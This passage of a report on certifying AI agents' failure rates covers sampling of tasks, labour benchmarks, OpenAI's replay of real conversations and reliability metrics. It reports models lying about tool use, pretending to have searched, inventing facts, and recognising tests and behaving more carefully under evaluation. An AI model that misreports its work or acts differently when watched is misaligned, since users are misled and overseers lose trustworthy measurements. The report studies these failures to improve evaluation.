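If tasks are weighted by frequency, the agent would meet a 2% limit even though the rate is 6% for ten of its eleven customers. Wiesbrock gives a more serious example, in which a train's detector may miss at most one person in 100 million. The detector misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system appears to meet the requirement. But it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people, and twice as often as the requirement allows.

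Wiesbrock's remedy is to apply the limit to each group separately. The tester picks a group and draws all other attributes from that group's own distribution. If one group of customers sends more disputes than another, for example, a test that gave both the same mix of tasks would misstate what each experiences.

Separate error limits need not be equal. Gariel and colleagues would set maximum error rates for particular weather, light and distances, and might accept worse performance in situations that are both rare and less dangerous. They would still require the network to perform well when another aircraft is very close. That reasoning works for distances, but it would not justify giving people worse service because they belong to a small group.

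Testing every group separately quickly becomes impractical. Ten languages, four age bands and three kinds of request already make 120 combinations, and each needs enough cases for its own estimate. A certifier will have to choose the groups in advance, based on the law and likely harm. If the developer chooses them after seeing the results, it can leave out any group for which the system performed badly.

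### New products and changing users

The shop can sample the requests that its clerks handled before the agent arrived. Many developers can't do this, because a new product may have no earlier use to sample. Strigini and Littlewood think that engineers can often judge how a physical plant will use its control system. They are less hopeful about systems that work closely with people, because users find uses for new functions that nobody foresaw. Adding one feature can also change how people use the others. If the agent began to offer store credit, fewer customers might ask for a partial refund.

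A certifier can still make a conditional statement that gives the failure rate for each stratum and the mix it has assumed. If a shop knows nothing about its future mix, it can conclude from the rates above only that the agent will fail on between 1% and 20% of requests. If it is sure that disputes will stay below 10%, the failure rate cannot exceed 5.6%, the rate if disputes made up 10% of requests and partial refunds made up the rest. These bounds assume that the rates for the strata are exact, and accounting for sampling error would widen them.

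Once the product is in use, the developer can compare the real mix of requests with the assumed profile. Strigini and Littlewood advise doing so, although they know of no definitive measure of a profile's accuracy. They also warn that an error too small to affect a claim of one failure in 1,000 can invalidate a claim of one in a million. Suppose the profile omits a kind of request that makes up one in 100,000 requests, and the product always fails on it. If the failure rate on all other requests is one in 1,000, including the omitted kind raises the overall rate by about 1%, but if it is one in a million, the overall rate becomes eleven times as high.

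The distribution of tasks is harder to specify for open-ended assistants. Nessler and colleagues think it is entirely possible to test how an assistant responds to typical first prompts, and that such tests could be a basis for certification. The certifier needs a clear profile of the intended user. For a navigation system, the certifier can assume an experienced driver, but for an app that identifies mushrooms, the certifier has to expect people who will eat any mushroom labeled edible. A user who dislikes the assistant's first reply rewords the prompt and tries again. Nessler and colleagues compare this to a directed search through the model's possible outputs, and they consider the outcome nearly impossible to predict.

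Their pessimism is justified for a fixed list of prompts, because a user's second message depends on the system under test. A tester could instead draw people at random from the intended users, each with a task of their own, and let them work with the assistant until they finish or give up. Each session is then one test case, and the failure rate is the fraction of sessions that fail. This covers ordinary rewording as often as users do it, but not someone determined to get a forbidden answer. It also costs far more than replaying a list.

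People also change their requests as they learn what a system can do. Customers may notice that the refund agent approves damage claims without a photograph, and send more of them. Others may trust it with complicated cases that they would once have taken to a clerk. Nessler and colleagues describe users as typically mistrustful at first and overconfident later. A sample from the first week would contain beginners' cautious requests, so a certifier would do better to sample from experienced users after a trial period. The certificate would still describe behaviour only at that date, and would lapse if requests later changed too much.

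### Domains that nobody can define

A critic can accept all this for refunds and still argue that an open domain has no distribution to sample. People ask a general assistant about tax, grief, chemistry and football, and tomorrow they will ask about something else, so any list of task types and their probabilities would be arbitrary.

Nessler and colleagues grant that there is no formula for such a distribution, but they need only a procedure for drawing from it. Similarly, a pollster has no equation for a country's opinions but can question people drawn at random from a register. "Choose a random registered user, then a random session of theirs from last month" defines a distribution over sessions, however varied their subjects. The wording also fixes the weights, since drawing a user first gives every user equal weight, while drawing directly from all sessions gives heavy users more.

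The reply works where the tasks already exist and testers can get access to them. But there is no list of next year's users, and "everything people might ask an assistant" is not a procedure, because two testers would carry it out differently. A certifier could test whether a written procedure is specific enough by giving it to two independent teams and comparing their samples. If disputes make up 5% of one team's sample and 15% of the other's, and chance can't explain the gap, the certifier has to rewrite the procedure before anyone measures a failure rate.

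## Drawing test tasks from real work and real use

Testers who invent the cases they sample from have to guess what people will ask for. They can instead collect work that people have already been paid to do, which usually comes with a finished example for comparison. They can also use records of an AI system's use. These show what users ask and how often, but rarely include the right answer.

### Two samples of paid work

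Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, around 44 US occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Among the occupations in each sector with at least 60% digital tasks, they chose those with the highest total wages. They used GPT-4o to classify the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation as digital or not.

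Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that a professional produced. About five reviewers checked each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation.

An expert from the same occupation grades the model by reading the request and ranking unlabelled deliverables, one of which a human produced. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. OpenAI collected three deliverables per task from each model and had three experts grade each one, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time. The graders could sometimes guess which model had produced a deliverable, since Grok occasionally referred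 to itself by name.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index*, a project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, from jobs that freelancers had done for clients. They began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and dropped any that require physical labour, a long wait for results, or files that their grading platform couldn't handle. For the remaining 43 categories, they recruited 358 freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each. They started with 550 projects and ended with 240, in 23 categories. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

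Three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

### The same model at 39% and 1.7%

When the two benchmarks appeared in October 2025, they gave very different impressions of how much paid work AI could do. The best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

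Much of the gap comes from differences in the kind of work tested. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Their own projects include architectural drawings, animated videos and games, and took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, compared with about seven hours for a GDPval task. A buyer who asked only for the success rate on "real paid work" could be given the result from either set of tasks.

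The failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In 23%, the experts preferred the model's work. The rest, almost half, were usable but weaker than the human version. GPT-5 did not win 61% of its comparisons. Even if it lost all of those, only about 18% of its deliverables would have been unfit for use. A certificate based on GDPval could therefore report a failure rate of 61% or 18% for the same work.

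Scores on both benchmarks have since risen, although GDPval's have become harder to interpret. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025), a personal blog post from December, discusses a figure of 70.9% against professionals for GPT-5.2. The tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for its current flagship model, list no GDPval score. The most recent results come from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and has adapted the published tasks. On version 2.1 of its adaptation, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1,866.

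An Elo rating, which comes from chess, expresses how often one competitor beats another. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Artificial Analysis found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on version 2. On the usual scale, the older model would be preferred about 56% of the time. That comparison is useful, but a client couldn't tell from it how often either model's work was acceptable. The ratings also wouldn't change if every model improved equally.

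The Remote Labor Index still reports a success rate. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists a best result of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, followed by 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the top score in July as 16.1%. The difference may come from whether the ten public projects are counted, since 38 successes in all 240 projects is 15.8% and 37 in the 230 private ones is 16.1%.

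Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, states that there is no confidence interval for these rates. With 38 successes in 240, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 21%. This range assumes the projects are a random sample of some population, but freelancers chose which of their past jobs to offer.

Some of the increase from 2.5% comes from more generous test conditions rather than better models. The original agents could spend up to $30 on a project. For the newer results, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, allowed up to 24 hours, and added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but a client who gives the same model $30 and no critic should expect worse results.

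### When the grader is a model

Expert grading is slow, so certifiers will want to automate it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. It set the threshold so that the judge passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, in line with the human graders. The center then tried the judge on two newer models.

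| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, but it credited the systems that someone would now want to certify with more than twice their actual success rate. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive one from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file.

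Human grading has its own uncertainty. Experts agreed with each other on 71% of GDPval comparisons. Agreement was 94.4% on the Remote Labor Index, but nearly all the deliverables in that test failed, and two people who each approved 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. The 94.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that graders can recognise acceptable work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the deliverables become more complex.

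### What the samples leave out

GDPval covers self-contained computer work that experienced professionals consider typical of 44 American occupations. Each occupation has the same number of tasks, however many people work in it, so the overall score averages over occupations, not jobs or hours. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work and tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people.

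They also put the full context of each task into the request, which few managers do. In a separate experiment, they cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find a figure in the reference files. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter versions because it struggled to work out the missing context.

The Remote Labor Index represents finished freelance projects whose makers were willing and authorised to sell them. It probably lacks confidential work and jobs that a client cancelled halfway. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires a team or contact with the client, such as project management and tutoring, and 41 of Upwork's 64 categories do not appear. They consider the index highly representative of remote knowledge work, partly because its average project takes as long as the average job in a random sample from Upwork, but two collections of work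 with the same average length can have a very different mix of tasks.

Task length is an unreliable guide to difficulty for AI. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as human working time rose. Current models can take minutes to produce some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music. Reweighting results by task length could therefore correct GDPval's sample but not the Remote Labor Index's.

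A much larger sample would help with some of these problems. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 6,000 tasks based on the same Labor Department list, with over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. But it was limited to text tasks that a language model could attempt, so its results describe only that part of people's jobs.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to accompany real usefulness. They warn that high scores would not show that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the benchmarks' tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

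A shop with an AI refund agent would learn little from either score, because both samples exclude conversations with customers. It could still use the same method by having experienced clerks compare the agent's decisions on past requests with the original decisions, without knowing which were the agent's.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Once a system is in use, testers can draw tasks from its records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI, where they work, tried this with ChatGPT. They wanted to estimate, before the company released a new model, how often it would misbehave.

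The procedure draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and the new model writes the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the reply for each misbehaviour on a fixed list. The share of replies that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast rate for that misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

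As a certificate requires, this keeps real requests in their real proportions, although drawing by message gives heavy users more weight.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The list of 20 categories of misbehaviour includes forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. Another category, "calculator hacking", appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

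For GPT-5.4 they preregistered their predictions, meaning that they put them on public record before looking at the outcomes. They made three claims.

- The simulation would forecast rates better than simply assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.
- It would also do better than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real user prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past.
- No new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

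The paper openly describes complications in the history of these preregistered predictions. The researchers filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found and corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, although each correction made their own method look worse.

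### How the forecasts turned out

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues could compare it with the difficult prompts in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of forbidden content in each of three releases. In 13 of these cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the difficult prompts got it right in seven (54%).

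Three of the six errors from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. None of the models gave an extremist reply to those prompts, so the prompts couldn't show a change. In real use, extremist replies were 18 times as common with GPT-5.1 as with GPT-5.

Before a release, however, nobody knows which rates will change by that much. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and the difficult prompts 16 times (59%), a smaller advantage than in the headline comparison.

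The first preregistered claim failed. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. If a forecast gives a rate p, and K of N sampled replies misbehave, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. The simulation beat the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in the test for an improvement). A few categories account for most of this. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

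| Misbehaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was excellent, whereas the old rate was a poor guide because the rate had tripled. But compared with assuming that rates would stay the same, the simulation lost slightly more on fabricated facts than it gained on lying about tools. That assumption is hard to beat when rates change little, as was often the case between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

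For calculator hacking, the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Someone with a pass mark of 10 per 100,000 would have approved GPT-5.4 based on the simulation, but its real rate was more than three times that. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method as it stands.

The evidence for the second claim was stronger. The simulation beat the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they made one of the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

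On the third claim, the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. That conclusion assumes the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence for its sensitivity is calculator hacking, which the audit would have found before GPT-5.1 was released if OpenAI had been running it then.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates over 60 pairs. A high correlation is easy to get here because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. Someone who knew only that fabricated facts outnumber extremist replies would get one too. It is more useful to know that forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. That is accurate enough to notice that a problem has grown tenfold, but not to certify that a rate of 1% is below a limit of 2%.

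### Changed prompts or an unrealistic test

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the test environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own period of use. This gives three rates for the same model, and the overall error is the product of two ratios:

forecast / actual = (forecast / second run) × (second run / actual)

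The forecast and the second run differ only in their prompts, so the first ratio measures the effect of changed prompts. The second run and the actual rate both come from GPT-5.4's own period, so the second ratio measures the effect of the test environment.

The two effects can cancel out. If old prompts halved the estimated rate and the test environment doubled it, the forecast would be right by accident. A certifier who checked only the final figure could not tell whether the next forecast would be accurate.

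The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since dealt with it, but they would need a new forecast to measure how much that helps.

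This is fairly good news for certification, because engineers can fix a test environment but can't get next month's prompts in advance. However, the finding applies to successive versions of one product, and the researchers warn against expecting the same when a new model can do things the old one could not.

### Simulating the tools

Agents make the environment much harder to reproduce. A chatbot's reply depends mainly on the conversation, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on or changes the state of an outside system. If the shop replays a refund request from March, the order database will have changed since then. If the tester connects an untested agent to the real payment system, its mistakes will cost real money.

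Williams and colleagues explored a way around this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. A language model stood in for the tools and wrote the response that each call would probably have produced. They gave it four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call could receive an identical result, including any temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could actually run commands;
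- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

In the realism test, GPT-5.4 saw one real continuation and one simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about the rate expected from guessing.

A simulation that another model can't distinguish from reality may still produce the wrong failure rate, especially if the researchers tuned it against that same model, as they did here. It is therefore more reassuring that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in the simulated sessions as in the real ones. Coding sessions are also easier to simulate, because OpenAI had the complete code for them. To simulate the refund agent's sessions in the same way, the shop would need to have saved the state of its orders, stock and payments at the time of each request.

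### Systems that recognise a test

Realism also matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. The tests often contained plain clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

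A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning during the work. In tests of whether models follow their developers' intentions, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how someone would oversee or judge its work, which the researchers call metagaming, in 62% to 76% of those tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

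An AI system's ability to recognise tests undermines its certificate because the stated rate is supposed to apply when nobody is testing. Suppose a refund agent recognises 99% of test cases and wrongly identifies 5% of real requests as tests. It double-checks every amount in the requests it identifies as tests and fails on 0.1% of them, but it fails on 3% of the others.

| | Share taken for tests | Failure rate |
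|---|---|---|
| In the test | 99% | 0.13% |
| At work | 5% | 2.9% |

The agent would easily pass a 2% limit in testing and then exceed it every day in use. More testing would not reveal the problem, because a larger sample would only estimate the 0.13% more precisely. Matching the mix of requests would not help either if every test customer is called "Test User".

This can happen without the agent intending to deceive. Developers train and check their models on tasks in a recognisable format, and a model can learn to be especially careful with that format. The written reasoning gives some evidence that thoughts about being tested affect behaviour. Monitoring models that read it judged that such thoughts influenced decisions more often in the traditional tests of intentions than in the simulation. These judgements depend on the reasoning being complete and honest, and Williams and colleagues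 warn that future models' reasoning may be harder to read.

Replaying real conversations largely removes the clues that distinguish a test from real use. On all three measures, the rates in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. A certifier could routinely make the same comparison by asking a model to tell test cases from ordinary ones. If the model nearly always succeeds, the certifier should improve the test before trusting the failure rate.

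### Who can get the records

Records of use have gaps that an outside certifier can't fill. The ChatGPT study includes only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and companies that build on OpenAI's models through its API. Much of the work for which a business would want a certificate is therefore excluded, and failures may be more or less common in that work.

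Privacy rules can also change the tasks. OpenAI automatically removed identifying information before using the conversations and published only aggregate rates. That is appropriate, but removing names can hide failures. For example, an agent that confuses customers with the same name will never do so in a test that replaces each name with a unique code.

The most serious difficulty is that the developer controls the records. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published text (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the model, its raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire, but METR does not list any user conversations among the materials it received.

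Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could estimate how often a model misbehaves using public data. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent records. The estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could therefore detect some large differences without anyone's permission, but could not certify a rate. The researchers don't know whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models, since its conversations all come from ChatGPT.

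A certifier could write the sampling and grading programs, have the developer run them on its own computers, and receive only the counts. The certifier would then need a way to check that the developer ran the programs on all eligible conversations. Access is easier for a deployed product, because the shop holds its own refund conversations and can share them with a certifier under contract, even if the model's developer objects.

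### From misbehaviour to task success

Even a perfect version of the ChatGPT study would not show how often the model does its job. The grader checks a single reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a refund agent that politely and honestly pays €40 instead of €60 commits none of them. The agent may also write a faultless reply and then make a mistake three messages later. In early experiments with ChatGPT, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but a refund isn't complete until the agent has sent the money.

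The accuracy of the forecasts also doesn't show that the grader was right, because the same grader produced both the forecasts and the rates measured after the release. If it missed half of all fabricated facts both before and after the release, the forecast would look accurate even though both rates would be half the true one. A certificate for task success needs an independent check of the answers as well as realistic requests.

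The shop can get both by combining the two sources. It draws a random sample of last month's conversations, restores the orders as they stood at the time, and lets the new agent handle each request with payments switched off. Two clerks settle the same requests separately, without seeing the agent's decision, and a supervisor resolves their disagreements. Someone has to play the customer after the agent's first reply, so the test will be less realistic from that point on.

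## What it means for a system to be reliable

When the shop's tester runs each sampled request once, the resulting failure rate is an average. The shop can't tell from it whether a customer who asked again tomorrow would get the same answer, whether different wording would change the outcome, or whether the agent recognises the requests it is likely to get wrong.

### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

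Suppose two refund agents each settle 90% of requests correctly. The steady agent always gets the same 90% right and fails on the other 10%, while the erratic agent has a 90% chance of settling each request correctly. A tester gives both agents the same requests five times.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of success in all five runs | 90% | 59% |
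| Chance of success in at least one run | 90% | 99.999% |

The erratic agent gets a request right five times in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and wrong five times in a row with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Researchers call the chance of success in all k runs pass^k and the chance of at least one success pass@k. If p is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, then over all tasks

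pass^k = average of pᵏ

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The two invented agents are the extremes. Any agent that averages 90% has a pass^5 between 59% and 90%, but the average alone isn't enough to calculate the exact figure. Real agents fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

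A programmer who can easily check each attempt should prefer the erratic agent, because she can run it five times and keep a version that works. The shop should prefer the steady agent, because its clerks can learn which requests the agent gets wrong and handle those themselves, and because two customers with the same claim will get the same answer. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an airline whose agent approves a refund in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two risks its reputation and possibly a lawsuit.

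Retries also help fraudsters. If the erratic agent rejects a false claim nine times in ten, a fraudster who submits it five times has a 41% chance of getting paid. With the steady agent, he gains nothing by trying again.

A low pass^5 does not mean the agent will fail more often on a stream of different requests. Given five requests drawn at random, either agent has a 59% chance of resolving all of them, and both would have a certified failure rate of 10%.

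### Four dimensions and their formulas

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries treat reliability. They divide it into four dimensions: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on the harm that failures do. They measure these dimensions with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

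**Consistency.** The main metric is outcome consistency. The tester runs each of T tasks several times and records the share of successes, p̂, for each task:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

The steady agent scores 1. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, because the metric is meant to be separate from accuracy. Over many runs, the erratic agent would score 0.64, and an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would score 0. With only five runs, luck raises their average scores to about 0.71 and 0.2, respectively. Other metrics compare an agent's actions, their order and their cost across runs.

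To score **robustness**, the tester divides the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its original accuracy and caps the result at 1. If rewording the requests lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%, the score is 0.9. The ratio compares only totals, so an agent that, after rewording, fails ten tasks it had passed and passes ten it had failed still scores 1.

**Predictability.** An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so that it is right on 80% of the tasks for which it gives 80% confidence. To measure this, the tester sorts N results into groups by confidence. For a group b with n_b results, c̄_b is the average confidence and ȳ_b the share that were right:

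calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Suppose the refund agent reports 95% confidence on 800 requests and gets 760 of them right, which is 95%. On another 200 it reports 90% confidence but gets only 110 right, or 55%. The second group has a gap of 35 points and makes up a fifth of the requests, so the calibration score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.93. Despite this high score, a shop that paid out automatically at 90% confidence would send 90 wrong refunds from that group alone.

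Good calibration can also be useless. The erratic agent could report 90% confidence on every request and be perfectly calibrated, but the shop would not know which requests to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often an agent reports higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure. A steady agent that recognised the 10% of requests it fails would score perfectly on both measures, and the shop could send those requests to a clerk.

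**Safety.** One metric, compliance, is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. The other is harm severity, which covers only the tasks with a violation:

harm severity score = 1 − average of w

The weight w is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one, and only the worst violation in each task counts. Fixing small problems can lower this score because it depends on the average severity of the violations that remain. An agent with nine minor violations and one serious one scores 0.675, but it scores 0 if its developer fixes only the minor ones. The score therefore makes sense only together with compliance. The study multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity to get an overall safety score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their combined reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. A certificate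 avoids this problem by setting a separate pass mark for serious failures.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each agent attempted each task five times.

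The researchers set the temperature to zero for the models that allowed it. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, so any remaining variation had to come from sources such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. In further runs, they used five paraphrases of each task, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, or changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

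Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The dimensions also moved at different speeds:

- Outcome consistency stayed low in all models. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so.
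- Most agents coped well with faulty tools and changed data formats, but many still did worse when someone merely rephrased the instructions.
- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
- Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare.

Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the scores are calculated. If an agent goes from always failing a task to solving it half the time, its accuracy on that task rises from 0 to 50% while its consistency falls from 1 to 0. The scores for tool faults and data formats make up two ninths of the combined score and were already near their maximum, so they had little room to rise. Neither point explains away the low consistency of the best models, the finding that matters most to a buyer.

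Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of real work and that they tried only one set of surrounding software on each. They used a language model to judge safety violations, and some of its judgments may be wrong. They also call their choice of metrics subjective. A temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The study did not cover deliberate attacks.

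### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. If a model fails on an identifiable set of tasks, its developers can investigate those tasks and its users can avoid them, but neither group can do much about failures that change from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would not need twelve metrics, because it would also be perfectly consistent and could be certain of every answer. They consider this irrelevant to current models, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

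The sceptic's argument does get stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. At an average of 99.9%, pass^5 must lie between 99.5% and 99.9%, so the steady and erratic agents differ by at most 0.4 points, compared with 31 points at 90%. The shop would still want to know which ten of its 10,000 daily requests would fail, but it would have less reason to worry about consistency.

Agents are not close to that level on demanding work. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that the company's agents succeed on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard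 for an employee.

There is also evidence that the different kinds of reliability do not simply rise together. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, funded a Stanford study of more than 500 image models that recognised animal species, cancers or types of land use. The researchers used five metrics:

- accuracy on data like the training data;
- accuracy on slightly different data;
- recognition of unfamiliar inputs;
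- calibration;
- resistance to tampering.

Almost every change to the training improved only one aspect of reliability. For example, adding edited copies of the training images improved performance on slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration. CSET warns that performance in real use, which nobody had measured, might not improve either.

The exception was pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large body of loosely related data. It raised the combined score by more than 10% but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data. This partly supports the sceptic, since one general improvement made models more reliable in several ways at once. But the language models in the Princeton study all had extensive pre-training, and their consistency was still poor. A certifier therefore can't assume that a well-calibrated agent will also withstand rewording, and has to test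 for both properties if the buyer needs them.

### How the required success level changes a verdict

A buyer also has to decide what success rate is high enough. METR's time horizons show how much depends on that choice. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it is 80%. Both horizons measure task difficulty in human working time, and the agent is usually several times faster.

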